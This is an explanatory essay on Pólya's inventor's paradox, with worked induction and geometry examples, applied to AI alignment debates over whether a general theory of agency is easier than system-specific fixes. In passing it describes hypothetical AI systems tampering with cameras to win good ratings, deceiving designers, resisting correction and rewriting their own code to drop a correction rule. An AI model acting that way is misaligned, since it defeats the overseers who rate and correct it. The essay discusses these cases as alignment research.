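# Pólya's inventor's paradox and the case for a general theory of agency in AI alignment

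## What is the inventor's paradox, and when is the general problem easier?

The inventor's paradox is that a more ambitious problem can be easier to solve than the narrower problem it contains. The mathematician George Pólya named it in *How to Solve It* (1945), a handbook of problem-solving methods.

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, even when those systems are very capable, make an argument that resembles Pólya's. They want to understand agents in general before they correct particular AI systems. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour can be described as choosing actions to reach goals. People, firms and some AI systems are agents in this sense. The standard model of a rational agent is *expected utility maximisation*. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility. For each action, it multiplies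 each outcome's utility by the probability that the action leads to that outcome, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. If it must choose between a sure 4 units of utility and a coin toss for 10 or nothing, it tosses the coin, because the toss has an expected utility of half of 10, which is 5.

### Two ways of being more ambitious

In his short entry on the paradox, Pólya claims that "the more ambitious plan may have more chances of success", provided it is based on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present" and not on mere pretension. Elsewhere in the book, he defines an unsolved problem A as more ambitious than another unsolved problem B if solving A would fully solve B, while solving B would give at most some information about A.

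Alexander Bogomolny separates two ways a problem can meet that definition in *Inventor's Paradox*, a page on his mathematics site Cut the Knot. A statement is *stronger* if it gives more information about the same objects, and *more general* if it covers more objects. "Every number on this list is below 1.9" is stronger than "every number on this list is below 2", while "every number on these ten lists is below 2" is more general. Strictly speaking, a more general statement is also stronger, since it implies the special one, but strengthening and generalizing help for different reasons.

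### Why a stronger statement can be easier to prove

Let S(n) be the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². We want to prove that S(n) < 2 for every positive whole number n. The obvious tool is mathematical induction, which means proving the statement for n = 1 and then proving that if it holds for some number k (the *induction hypothesis*), it also holds for k + 1.

The case n = 1 is immediate, since 1 < 2. For the step, suppose that S(k) < 2. Then

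S(k + 1) = S(k) + 1/(k + 1)² < 2 + 1/(k + 1)²

and the attempt stalls, because the right-hand side is above 2. As far as the hypothesis goes, S(9) could be 1.995, and adding the next term, 1/100, would break the bound. In reality the sums stay well clear of 2. Fakcharoenphol (2022), in *01204211 Discrete Mathematics Lecture 4c*, lists the first five as 1, 1.25, 1.361, 1.4236 and 1.4636, with rounding. So there is a gap, but the hypothesis S(k) < 2 contains no information about its size. Bogomolny, in *An Inequality*, puts the obstacle in the right-hand side, which stands still while the left-hand side grows.

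Now try to prove more, namely that S(n) ≤ 2 − 1/n. For n = 1 both sides equal 1. For the step, suppose that S(k) ≤ 2 − 1/k. Adding the next term gives

S(k + 1) ≤ 2 − 1/k + 1/(k + 1)²

Since (k + 1)² is larger than k(k + 1), the new term 1/(k + 1)² is smaller than 1/(k(k + 1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). Substituting that in, the two 1/k terms cancel:

S(k + 1) < 2 − 1/k + 1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 2 − 1/(k + 1)

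This is the claim for k + 1, so the induction goes through. And because 1/n is positive, S(n) < 2 follows at once.

Fakcharoenphol credits the discovery of the bound 2 − 1/n to a "mysterious" moment, but it seems less so if one asks how big a gap the proof needs. After n terms, the sum must be far enough below 2 to leave room for all the remaining terms. Those terms add up to less than 1/n, by the same comparison as above, so a gap of 1/n is enough. Looking ahead to the remaining terms is a small example of the vision Pólya requires in his proviso.

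The same mechanism is available in any proof by induction. *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* (2013) explains that the conjecture is both a task and a tool, because the prover must establish it for the next case but may use it for the present one. The course notes *Mathematical induction* (2010) describe strengthening the conjecture as "more to prove, but more to prove it with". Strengthening does not always help. S(n) ≤ 1.7 is also true and stronger than S(n) < 2, but induction on it fails as before because the right-hand side is still a constant.

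Pólya's example is the sum of cubes. He notices that 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100 = 10² and guesses that the sum of the first n cubes is always a square. Induction on that guess fails, because knowing that the sum is *some* square doesn't show that it will still be a square after adding (n + 1)³. A more specific guess is that the sum equals (1 + 2 + … + n)², or (n(n + 1)/2)². The inductive step then follows by algebra, because (n(n + 1)/2)² + (n + 1)³ = ((n + 1)(n + 2)/2)².

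Sometimes a failed proof shows which stronger claim to prove instead. *Mathematical induction* gives an example with the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, in which each number from the third on is the sum of the previous two. The goal is to prove by induction that Fₙ² + Fₙ₊₁² = F₂ₙ₊₁. The induction step needs a second identity, 2FₙFₙ₊₁ + Fₙ₊₁² = F₂ₙ₊₂, and proving that one by induction needs the first. Proving both together as a single statement works because the induction step can then use both identities.

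### Why a more general problem can be easier to solve

Pólya illustrates generalization with a problem from solid geometry. Given a straight line and a regular octahedron (a solid with eight triangular faces, like two square pyramids joined base to base), both in fixed positions, the task is to find a plane that contains the line and cuts the octahedron's volume in half.

The direct method is to rotate a plane about the line and compute the volume on one side. That volume depends on which edges and faces the plane crosses, so the calculation splits into cases. Pólya instead replaces the octahedron with any solid that has a centre of symmetry, meaning a point O such that for every point in the solid, the point equally far from O on the opposite side is also in the solid. Any plane through O halves such a solid, because reflection through O maps the part on one side of the plane exactly onto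 the part on the other. So the answer is the plane containing the line and O. If the line passes through O, any plane containing the line works. The octahedron's centre of symmetry is the point where its three long diagonals cross, so the same answer solves the original problem.

The general problem is easier here because it leaves out the edges, faces and angles, which tempt the solver to calculate but aren't needed for the answer. Without them, the centre of symmetry is almost the only thing left to use. The solution doesn't use induction, so the advantage doesn't come from a stronger hypothesis.

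Computer programs also generalize claims to make them easier to prove. The Boyer–Moore theorem provers, a family of programs dating from the 1970s, search for induction proofs automatically. *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* describes one such proof about the Ackermann function, a function of two whole numbers that grows extremely fast. The goal is to show that y < ack(x, y). Partway through, the prover has to show that y + 1 < ack(x, ack(x + 1, y)), and it may assume that y < ack(x + 1, y) and that ack(x + 1, y) < ack(x, ack(x + 1, y)). Replacing ack(x + 1, y) with a and ack(x, ack(x + 1, y)) with b gives a more general claim: if y < a and a < b, then y + 1 < b. This lemma holds for all whole numbers, and it is much easier to prove than anything about the Ackermann function. All but the earliest of these provers find it without human help.

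### Solving a problem and finding its solution

A special case is never harder than the general problem in the sense that a general solution also solves the special case, apart from the small step of applying it. For example, a proof that S(n) ≤ 2 − 1/n needs only one more line to prove that S(n) < 2, and any method for halving every centrally symmetric solid also halves the octahedron. But a solution can be harder to *find* when we look only at the special case.

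Pólya resolves the paradox by writing that the main achievement in solving the octahedron problem was to invent the general problem, after which only a minor part of the work remained. The usual account therefore makes generalising look a little easier than it is. Someone who is given the general problem finds it easy because another person has already picked out the centre of symmetry. A fair comparison would set the work of solving the special case directly against all the work of solving it through the general problem, including the search for the right generalisation.

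Automated theorem proving gives a rough measure of how much of the work in an induction proof lies in finding the right statement for the induction. In *Some observations on the logical foundations of inductive theorem proving*, Hetzl and Wong (2017) took 53 induction proofs of problems from a standard benchmark library. They kept only the induction axioms, the statements on which each proof performs its inductions, and a fairly simple program tried to reconstruct the rest. It succeeded on 48 of the 53 within a one-minute limit, in 3.3 seconds on average, so the remaining work was close to routine once the right statement was known. The sample is small and the problems are of modest size, so the balance may be different in research mathematics.

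Hetzl and Wong also describe cases where the detour is unavoidable. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, permits induction on any formula in its language. Restricting induction to formulas up to a fixed level of complexity gives a weaker system. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the weaker system cannot prove its own consistency, though full Peano arithmetic can prove it. The consistency statement has a simple form, a single "for all" claim, but every proof of it in Peano arithmetic must use induction on a formula more complex than the weaker system permits, and that formula is not part of the statement. The result shows that a proof needs this more complex formula, which may also be harder to find.

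Generalising a problem helps less often in ordinary practice than the textbook examples suggest. According to *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic*, it rarely helps with a conjecture that a human has supplied, because mathematicians learn in training to state their theorems generally enough. It helps mostly with conjectures that a machine generates in the middle of a proof.

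### Where the larger problem is worse

Generalising fails most simply when the larger claim is false. For example, straight lines joining points on a circle divide its interior into regions. One to five points give at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests that each new point doubles the count, but six points give at most 31. Cut the Knot lists this problem among the generalisations that lead people astray. In theorem proving, this error is called over-generalisation. The prover replaces a true goal with a false one, which it can never prove. As a safeguard, *Getting Saturated with Induction* (2024) describes a rule that lets a prover try induction on the generalised formula while keeping the original goal.

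In a worse failure, every special case has an answer but the general problem has no solution. The program "print 7 and stop" obviously halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly report, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. If such a procedure H existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If p halts, D loops forever, and if p does not halt, D stops. When run on its own text, D would then halt if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

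Henry Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, such as outputting 0 for every input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. To prove the theorem, suppose that programs that never halt lack the property (if they have it, work with the opposite property), and pick a program Q that has it. For any program P and input x, write a new program that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then runs Q on its own input. The new program has the property exactly when P halts on x. A general test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

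We can still prove things about one program or a well-chosen class of programs. According to *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic*, all but the earliest Boyer–Moore provers accept the definition of a new recursive function only after proving that the function terminates. They reject some functions that would have terminated, but every function they accept is guaranteed to terminate. This guarantee is more general than a proof about one program and less general than a proof about all programs.

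### When to generalise

Pólya recommends specialising just as readily. In his list of questions for a stuck problem-solver, he asks for a more general problem, a more special one and an analogous one, one after another. In one of his examples of specialising, two ships sail straight courses at constant speeds, and the problem is to find how close they come. He first supposes that one ship is at anchor, so the answer is the perpendicular distance from that ship to the other's course. He then observes that only relative motion matters, so subtracting one ship's velocity from both reduces the original problem to this special case.

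After solving a more general problem, one only has to apply the result to the original, whereas getting back from a more special problem takes a further idea, here the relativity of motion. Still, the special problem is usually a safer place to start. Pólya warns that generalizing and specializing are both riskier than switching to an equivalent problem, and that time spent on a side problem may be lost.

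No formula settles the choice. The mathematician Ian Stewart, in his 1990 foreword to Pólya's *How to Solve It*, calls the book's strategies guidelines that one has to read through experience, and reports that coaches for the International Mathematical Olympiads did not find that students learned to solve problems by following them. Still, the examples above suggest four questions to ask before trading a problem for a larger one:

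1. **What does the larger problem bring into view?** For the octahedron it was the centre of symmetry, and for the sum it was the room that later terms need. If nobody can name the feature, the plan fails Pólya's proviso.
2. **Does the larger problem have a solution?** Extreme cases and known impossibility results are the places to look. If the answer is no, a smaller class may still work.
3. **Does the extra ambition help with the solution?** The bound 2 − 1/n makes the induction step work, and the equally true bound 1.7 does not.
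4. **How much work is the return?** Checking that an octahedron has a centre takes a moment. If applying the general result to the original case takes as long as attacking that case directly, the detour has saved nothing.

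## Why do some alignment researchers want a general theory of agency first?

Some alignment researchers want to understand agents first, through a *general theory of agency* that would hold for bacteria, people, firms and AI systems alike. The alternative is *system-specific work*, which finds and corrects faults in a particular AI system or family of systems. In *The Plan* (2021), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for the general theory, which he expects to be "both easier to find" and "more useful" than a narrower one.

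Alignment may need a general theory of agency, and such a theory may be fairly easy to find, but neither claim implies the other. An indispensable theory could still take a century to find.

### Pólya's name in the alignment literature

Alignment researchers usually make this argument without mentioning Pólya, and Wentworth doesn't mention him in *The Plan*, so treating it as a case of the inventor's paradox is a reconstruction. One reader did make the link explicitly, in a comment on a 2022 essay by Wentworth about choosing research projects. The reader quotes Pólya's line about the more ambitious plan, names the paradox, and illustrates it with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 99. Pairing 1 with 99, 2 with 98 and so on gives 49 pairs that each add up to 100, with 50 left over, so the sum is 4,950. The same pairing works for any sum of this kind. But the reader thinks the paradox favours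 *worst-case alignment*, which is a different project from a general theory of agency.

Worst-case alignment is the search for a training method that keeps an AI system from deceiving its designers or resisting correction, whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes it in *My research methodology* (2021). He says this is a much higher bar than working in practice, and perhaps an impossible one, but that meeting it "could actually be easier". One reason is that he can reject a method after finding a single plausible way it could fail. Suppose people train an AI system by rating videos of the futures it predicts. The system might find a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the videos look wonderful while the real outcome is terrible. Christiano doesn't know how likely that is, but he can still drop the method and try another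 without running any experiments. He can also work with simple, extreme cases, since a worst-case method has to handle those too.

Christiano's third reason is that such a method would have a good chance of working even if future AI looks very different. This has more to do with how useful the method would be than with how easy it would be to find. None of his reasons requires a theory of bacteria or firms. He makes the problem more ambitious by asking for a method that works under more circumstances, whereas Wentworth wants a theory that covers more kinds of agent.

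### The argument, premise by premise

The full argument for a general theory of agency follows. "Need" marks a claim that a general solution is necessary, and "ease" marks a claim that the general problem is easier.

1. A correction fitted to one AI system, or *patch*, may not carry over to its successors. (Need)
2. The details of current systems hide the features that matter. (Ease)
3. Many kinds of agent constrain a theory better than one kind does. (Ease)
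4. So a general theory of agency is a better target than a collection of patches. (Conclusion)

The worry about successor systems has the widest support. A commenter on tsvibt's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* points out that nobody at Anthropic can offer a scientific theory that would justify extreme confidence that its techniques will extend to future models. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler argues that the problem is urgent because developers will immediately use the first very capable systems to build the next generation, and researchers who understand only the first generation will fall behind.

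Wentworth makes a related argument in the comments on *So you want to make marginal progress*. If a field has a hard central problem that its current approach can't solve, then progress on smaller problems within that approach probably won't carry over to the one that does. A critic replies that many fields have no such central problem. Wentworth answers that nearly all do, but that in some, including deep learning, people have already solved it and only smaller problems remain. The two could agree about everything except whether alignment still has an unsolved central problem, and the case for patches would then depend on that question.

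Even if patches don't carry over, we only need a theory that covers today's AI systems and their successors, not one that also covers bacteria. Needing such a theory also doesn't mean it is within reach. tsvibt accepts that the field needs much deeper understanding, but thinks alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done. He compares it to reaching the moon starting from the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the moon by eye, and most general work on agents is like mathematicians playing around, which does lead towards calculus but takes a very long time.

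The claim about details is closest to Pólya's octahedron example, where the edges and faces were a distraction. Wentworth says that alignment researchers lack the right *frames*, meaning they don't know which questions to ask, which approximations work, or what they can safely ignore. Engineers who launch satellites do know these things, and expect their knowledge to hold for the next mission. Without such knowledge, he argues, trial and error has no direction, because nobody can tell whether a change has brought the goal closer. People trying to reach the moon might, for example, keep extending the range of gliders, which wouldn't get them there.

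The parallel is incomplete, though. Anyone can check that the proof about centrally symmetric solids never uses the edges, but no one has a comparable proof that a neural network's architecture or training text is irrelevant to what it will do.

The remaining premise, about many kinds of agent, concerns evidence and has no counterpart in Pólya's examples. Suppose that every language model we examine has some trait. The trait might come from being an agent or from learning to imitate human writing, and examining more language models won't show which. A bacterium that swims towards sugar hasn't learned from human writing, so if it has the trait too, imitation can't fully explain it. Wentworth expects the general theory to be easier to find for this reason, since researchers can draw on data from biology, economics and machine learning. Richard Ngo, a researcher who left OpenAI to work independently,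 reasons similarly in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. Both researchers assume that bacteria, firms and AI systems have enough in common for one theory to cover them all, which other researchers dispute.

### MIRI: idealised agents and what breaks

*Agent foundations* is mathematical and conceptual research for alignment into what agents are and how they reason. Much of it began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's 2014 technical agenda started from idealised agents with unlimited computing power. MIRI reasoned that if nobody can write a program that would solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, then solving it takes more than engineering. The agenda used chess as a precedent,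 because in 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play, decades before computers could beat strong players.

AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter, is the nearest thing to Shannon's perfect player for agents in general. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, calls AIXI *dualistic* because it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. AIXI also has to be larger than its environment. The paper contrasts Alexei, a dualistic agent who is like someone playing a video game, with Emmy, an embedded agent who is part of the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand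 how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

One of their puzzles shows what can go wrong for Emmy. An agent has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It knows its own program, and before acting it looks for a proof of what each choice would bring. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" true, because in ordinary logic an if-statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that some agents of this design will find such a proof if they search for long enough. Alexei never has this problem because he doesn't reason about himself as part of the game.

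Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties an agent faces as part of the world into four problems: how to make decisions, how to model a world larger than itself, how to hand tasks to a more capable successor, and how to keep its own parts from working against the whole.

This method is closer to solving a special case than to Pólya's generalising. AIXI is a special case, simplified until the mathematics works, much as Pólya simplifies his problem about ships by supposing that one is at anchor. In both cases, getting back to the original problem takes a further idea, and no one has yet fully worked out that idea for embedded agents.

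### Wentworth: bacteria, markets and selection theorems

Wentworth objects that most of MIRI's past work was abstract without being general. He thinks its researchers mainly asked how to build an AI system with certain guarantees, such as goals that stay the same when the system modifies itself. His example is their work on *tiling agents*, which make copies of themselves. He says someone who wanted to understand agents in general would treat these as a first model of evolution, let the copies vary slightly, and compare the model with real organisms. MIRI's researchers instead modelled the agents as systems of formal proof that had to prove things about their successors, which nobody would choose as a description of bacteria. Wentworth adds that the criticism fits some people at MIRI much better than others, that MIRI has moved towards his view, and that he still considers it the best organisation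 for this kind of research.

His list of open questions starts with whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent, and whether it has a model of the world or a utility function. Similarly, he asks whether a trained neural network contains smaller agents, and what those agents want. Answering these questions requires a way to pick an agent out of a larger system, so he began with *abstraction*, the question of which summaries of a complicated system are worth keeping. He hopes for a "thermometer of abstraction", a tool that would extract the high-level concepts from any system in a standard form. Applied to a neural network, it could show whether the network has a concept of a tree, or of human values.

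After abstraction, Wentworth puts most of his hope in *selection theorems*. These are results about what internal structure a system must have if evolution, training or a market selected it for doing well. His starting point is that real search processes tend to find *broad* solutions, where many small changes to the system leave its performance intact, and *robust* ones, which keep working when the environment shifts a little. He lists informal arguments that such solutions will tend to be modular, compress information and pursue goals, and says the field needs proper versions of these arguments before engineers can use them.

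Modularity shows how large the step from an informal argument to a theorem can be. Suppose a network consists of two modules, each complicated inside, with only a few signals passing between them. The inside of a module can be rearranged in many ways without changing its signals, so many versions of the network perform equally well, and training should be more likely to find a design with many such versions than one with few. Commenters on Wentworth's 2022 essay objected that a network that is one big module can also have many interchangeable insides. Dividing it in two adds the requirement that the signals between the modules be right as well as the final output, which could leave less freedom. A selection theorem would have to show that training is still more likely to produce the modular network.

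Wentworth argues for theorems because a curve fitted to measurements of modularity in a thousand networks will probably work only until somebody builds something unlike those networks. If researchers know why modularity appears, they can check whether the reason still applies to the new design. The same worry applies to patches. He thinks theory also needs experiments, and notes that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. But in the 2022 essay he complains that alignment researchers mostly avoid the hard parts of the problem, often by proposing to leave them to a future AI. He counts "understand agency in general better" among those hard parts.

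### Ngo: one theory at every scale

Ngo wants a *scale-free* theory, one that holds at each scale from a country down to a company, a person and the competing parts of a person's mind. Jan Kulveit calls for something similar in *Hierarchical Agency*, and requires that the theory treat a group of agents as an agent too. This rules out a formalism in which agents vote and produce a contract, because a contract is not an agent.

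Ngo doubts that the standard model can meet this demand. Expected utility maximisation begins with an agent that already has beliefs and goals, and it works best for one-off choices between fixed options. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, covers some of what is missing. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs. When a prediction fails, the brain can change the belief behind it or act to make the belief true. A goal is a belief so rigid that acting is easier than changing it. But Ngo knows of no account within active inference of how goals inside one agent bargain and compete, as the goals of different people do. He proposes *coalitional agency*, in which every agent is made up of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent is made up of smaller ones.

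His main example against the standard model is a merger. Alice and Bob each value cake *linearly*, so that a tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. They want to combine into one expected utility maximiser. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under assumptions that seem reasonable, the merged agent's utility must be a weighted average of theirs. Say there are ten cakes. Alice's weight is w, Bob's is 1 − w, and Alice gets a cakes while Bob gets the other 10 − a. The merged agent's utility is then

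wa + (1 − w)(10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)a

so each cake moved from Bob to Alice changes it by 2w − 1. If w is 0.6, the change is +0.2 and Alice gets everything. That scores 6, compared with 5 for an even split and 4 if Bob gets all ten. If w is 0.4, Bob gets everything. If w is exactly 0.5, every division scores 5. The merged agent is then indifferent between them, and the offer of a single crumb could persuade it to hand all ten to either one.

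Tossing a coin for the cakes would be fair, but the merged agent can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes. The expected utility of a toss is the average of the two outcomes, and an average is never higher than both. When w is 0.6, the toss scores 5 and giving Alice everything scores 6. To prefer the toss when the two outcomes are equally good, an agent would have to violate the *independence axiom*, one of the assumptions behind expected utility maximisation. The axiom requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with a third option in the same proportion. Ngo notes that Garrabrant rejects the axiom for a similar reason, arguing that rational agents should be able to commit to values like fairness.

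Ngo thinks this points to something deeper than the roughness of any idealised model, because once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing in the merged agent protects their separate interests. The weighted average also depends on their true utilities, and each of them gains by exaggerating. With "I cut, you choose", neither has to report a utility. Alice sorts the ten cakes into two piles and Bob takes whichever he likes. If she makes piles of six and four, she ends up with four, so she makes two piles of five. Ngo suggests that groups of agents will settle on procedures like this, where each member does best by following the rules honestly.

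However, "I cut, you choose" also fails Kulveit's condition, because a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo acknowledges this difficulty and tries to recover beliefs and goals with more elaborate procedures. The subagents in his coalitional agent would form predictions through a betting market, bid at auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values.

### Replies to the cake example

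Several commenters think Ngo makes the standard model look worse than it is. One reply is that Alice and Bob should strike their deal before they know how things will turn out. Suppose their ingredients would make ten cakes for one of them or eleven for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who is easier to bake for. If they always divide the ingredients equally, each gets 5 cakes half the time and 5.5 the other half, an average of 5.25. If everything goes to whoever is easier to bake for, each gets 11 cakes half the time and none otherwise, an average of 5.5. People who value cake linearly will choose the second deal, as would the equally weighted merged agent. One of them still ends up with nothing, but both agreed to the gamble and expected to gain from it.

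The same commenter observes that the all-or-nothing result depends on utility being linear in the number of cakes. If each person's utility is instead the square root of that number, so each extra cake matters less, a merged agent that weights both people equally splits the ten cakes five and five. The total utility before weighting is then about 4.5, compared with 3.2 if one person gets all ten.

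Ngo accepts these points but replies that the solution fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. For example, if the cakes go to whoever is easier to bake for, both have a reason to misstate how easy they are to bake for.

Another commenter argues that two AI systems that merge should want a *Pareto-optimal* deal, meaning that no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. According to the commenter, a merger achieves this exactly when it produces an expected utility maximiser. If fairness calls for a coin toss, Alice and Bob can toss the coin before they merge to decide which maximiser to become. This answers the complaint that a merged agent can't prefer a toss, but not Ngo's other complaint, that the loser has a strong reason to back out.

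In his reply, Ngo compares the merger to a marriage. If two people divide their decisions, some of their choices will clash, and the result won't be Pareto-optimal. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything while giving full weight to the other's interests. Few people would agree to that, because nothing would make the deciding spouse keep considering the other's interests. Countries put up with the inefficiencies of democracy for the same reason. So the cake example doesn't refute the standard model for agents who can make binding deals and verify each other's values, and Ngo's case rests on agents who lack those abilities.

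People also disagree about whether advanced AI systems will be able to do this. One commenter suggests that two systems could jointly supervise the construction of a successor whose program both have inspected, then hand over their resources and shut down. Ngo replies that this works only if the program states its goals explicitly, and that it would not help two neural networks whose workings nobody can interpret.

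## Why do other researchers doubt that the general problem is the easier one?

Wentworth and Ngo both expect that one theory can cover bacteria, firms and AI systems, and that people can find it in time to use it. Critics give four reasons to doubt this. A single theory of agency may not exist. One well-chosen kind of AI system may be easier to understand than agents in general. Theorists may get too little feedback from experiments to notice their mistakes. And very capable AI may arrive before the theory does. Each reason concerns a different step of the argument, so a researcher can accept one and reject the others.

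### Agency may have no single theory

Wentworth assumes that many kinds of agent constrain a theory better than one kind does. That holds only if the same principles apply to all of them. In the essay *We are confused about agency*, a researcher in agent foundations doubts that they do. People in the field often use the title phrase to argue for more mathematical research before anyone builds more powerful AI. The author thinks, with about 65% confidence, that the phrase misdescribes what people know.

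The author thinks that expected utility maximisation works well for ideal agents, but that there may be no comparably neat theory of *bounded agents*, which, like all real agents, have limited time, memory and computing power. The author compares agency to biological life. Evolution shapes every living thing, most carry their genetic information in DNA, and thermodynamics limits what any of them can do. Within those limits, organisms use many different mechanisms, and no formula covers them all. Similarly, agents may face common problems and tend to solve them in similar ways without there being a single theory that explains the solutions.

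The author sees agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan, and considers it more useful to study the safety-relevant properties of particular algorithms than to settle the edge cases. When a commenter asks which of about twenty things are agents, the author counts a dog, Amazon and the AI model Claude, but not evolution by natural selection. The author finds it sometimes useful to call the United Kingdom an agent, but probably never useful to call the membrane of an *E. coli* bacterium one.

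Ngo replies in the comments that the standard model has anomalies that are clues to a better theory. He imagines physicists before Einstein who say they are confused about space and time. A sceptic could have told them that many equations already used space and time to make accurate predictions, and that they should work on whichever confusions mattered for the problem at hand. That would have been bad advice, because there was a much better theory to find.

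The author answers that Einstein did begin with a specific problem, the fact that light has the same measured speed for every observer in uniform motion, and that outside physics, science rarely advances by replacing one elegant theory with another. The author also regards AI safety as an engineering problem, closer to landing a person on the moon than to inventing relativity, and engineers usually succeed by removing particular obstacles. Another commenter accepts the moon landing comparison but thinks most of the remaining work is still science, because the field has only got about as far as Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, which relates a rocket's gain in speed to the fuel it burns.

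Ngo then concedes that his argument depends on there being a clean theory of bounded agents to discover, and he identifies this as the main disagreement. One commenter argues that we should expect such a theory because, if an agent's resources have a limit b, a good theory should approach the theory of unlimited agents as b grows. Ngo replies that any clean theory would have to pass this test, but that the test doesn't prove one exists. He is right, because different formulas can have the same limit. As b grows, 1 + 1/b and 1 + (sin b)/b both approach 1, so knowing the limit doesn't settle which formula is right or whether the right one is simple.

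A more direct reason to expect all agents to be alike is that those who depart from the standard model seem to lose out. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. Starting with tea, they pay to swap it for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and end up where they began, three pennies poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Evolution and markets should weed out agents who fall for it.

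But an agent can avoid the pump without fitting the standard model. Suppose someone prefers a sunny week in Rome to a rainy one, and has no preference between a week in Oslo and either of them. No utility for Oslo can express this, because it would have to equal both the utility of sunny Rome and the lower utility of rainy Rome. A trader might try to leave this person worse off by moving them from sunny Rome to Oslo and then to rainy Rome. They can prevent this by accepting only swaps for something they strictly prefer. So agents don't have to rank everything on one scale to avoid exploitation. That supports Ngo's complaints about the standard model, but it also removes one reason to think that all agents will converge on the same design.

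Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who posts as tsvibt, gives the best reply to this objection, also in the comments on the essay. He accepts the comparison with life but argues that it counts against the author. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist could have said that the subject was no longer confusing, without imagining what Darwin would add. Benson-Tilsen also agrees that no theory will remove all the complications. A laptop's operating system has to contain fiddly details for the keyboard, screen and wifi, but it is still built on clear principles that make it far easier to understand than a heap of machine code.

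This defends a general theory, but a less powerful one than the octahedron example suggests. Pólya had almost solved that problem once he found the centre of symmetry. The theory of evolution explains why bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, but a chemist who wants a new antibiotic still has to study the particular bacterium. A theory of agency could be just as deep and still leave most of the work on any given AI system undone.

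### One predictable system may be enough

Even if a general theory exists, alignment may not need it. Researchers who make this objection accept that patches may not carry over to later systems, but they deny that a theory of all agents is the only alternative. *We are confused about agency* points out that designing something that works predictably is often easier than checking whether an arbitrary thing does. Despite Rice's theorem, for example, programmers can write programs that they know how to verify.

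For AI, this means that researchers need to understand the one agent they intend to build. The author suggests aiming for a learning system whose knowledge people can read, and for *corrigibility*, which means reliably allowing others to correct you. In the author's view, someone who wants to know what makes an AI system trustworthy should study that directly, rather than study what a mind is and hope to learn about trustworthiness along the way.

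A general theory might also leave these problems unsolved. AIXI is about as well understood as an agent can be, but practical approximations of it tend to become opaque as they run, so we can't easily tell what they have learned even though we know the rule they learn by.

Much of alignment research already concentrates on a narrower class of systems. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) looks back at Paul Christiano's essay of the same title, published ten years earlier. Christiano thought people might build *prosaic AGI*, which is AI with general, roughly human-like abilities built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He expected that nobody would know how to align it, and that building it might not teach anyone how. So he made this case a priority, and rejected the view that useful work had to wait until people knew more about what powerful AI would look like. According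 to Morgan S, this became more or less the standard way of thinking in the field. Christiano's later search for worst-case methods is ambitious, but it stays within that narrower class.

In reply, tsvibt grants that nobody needs to understand all minds, or even most of them. But he doubts that anyone can design one working mind without understanding minds somewhat more generally, though he doesn't know how much more. His main reason is that a capable AI system may change itself. Its designers might build in a rule that it must accept correction, but the system could later rewrite its own program. To predict whether the rule would survive, they need to know which parts of a mind last through such a change. He considers this a central question about agency, so he thinks studying corrigibility overlaps heavily with studying agents.

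The comparison with verified programs has another weakness. A programmer chooses every line, whereas the developers of a neural network choose its architecture, data and training method. They then have to work out what the network does, more like someone who receives a finished program. They could restrict themselves to networks that are easier to inspect, but those networks may perform worse. The objection is therefore strongest if developers are willing to give up some performance for predictability.

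One commenter on the essay describes the goal as having the clarity of a nuclear engineer, who can calculate a power plant's energy output and radiation in advance and predict how it might fail. The engineer relies on a general theory of atomic nuclei but doesn't need a theory of every machine that produces power. The right level of generality for alignment could likewise lie somewhere between a theory of one language model and a theory of all agents.

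### Theorists may not notice when they are wrong

Wentworth thinks the details of current AI systems hide the features that matter. Critics argue that only experiments can show which details are irrelevant, and that agent foundations research includes few experiments.

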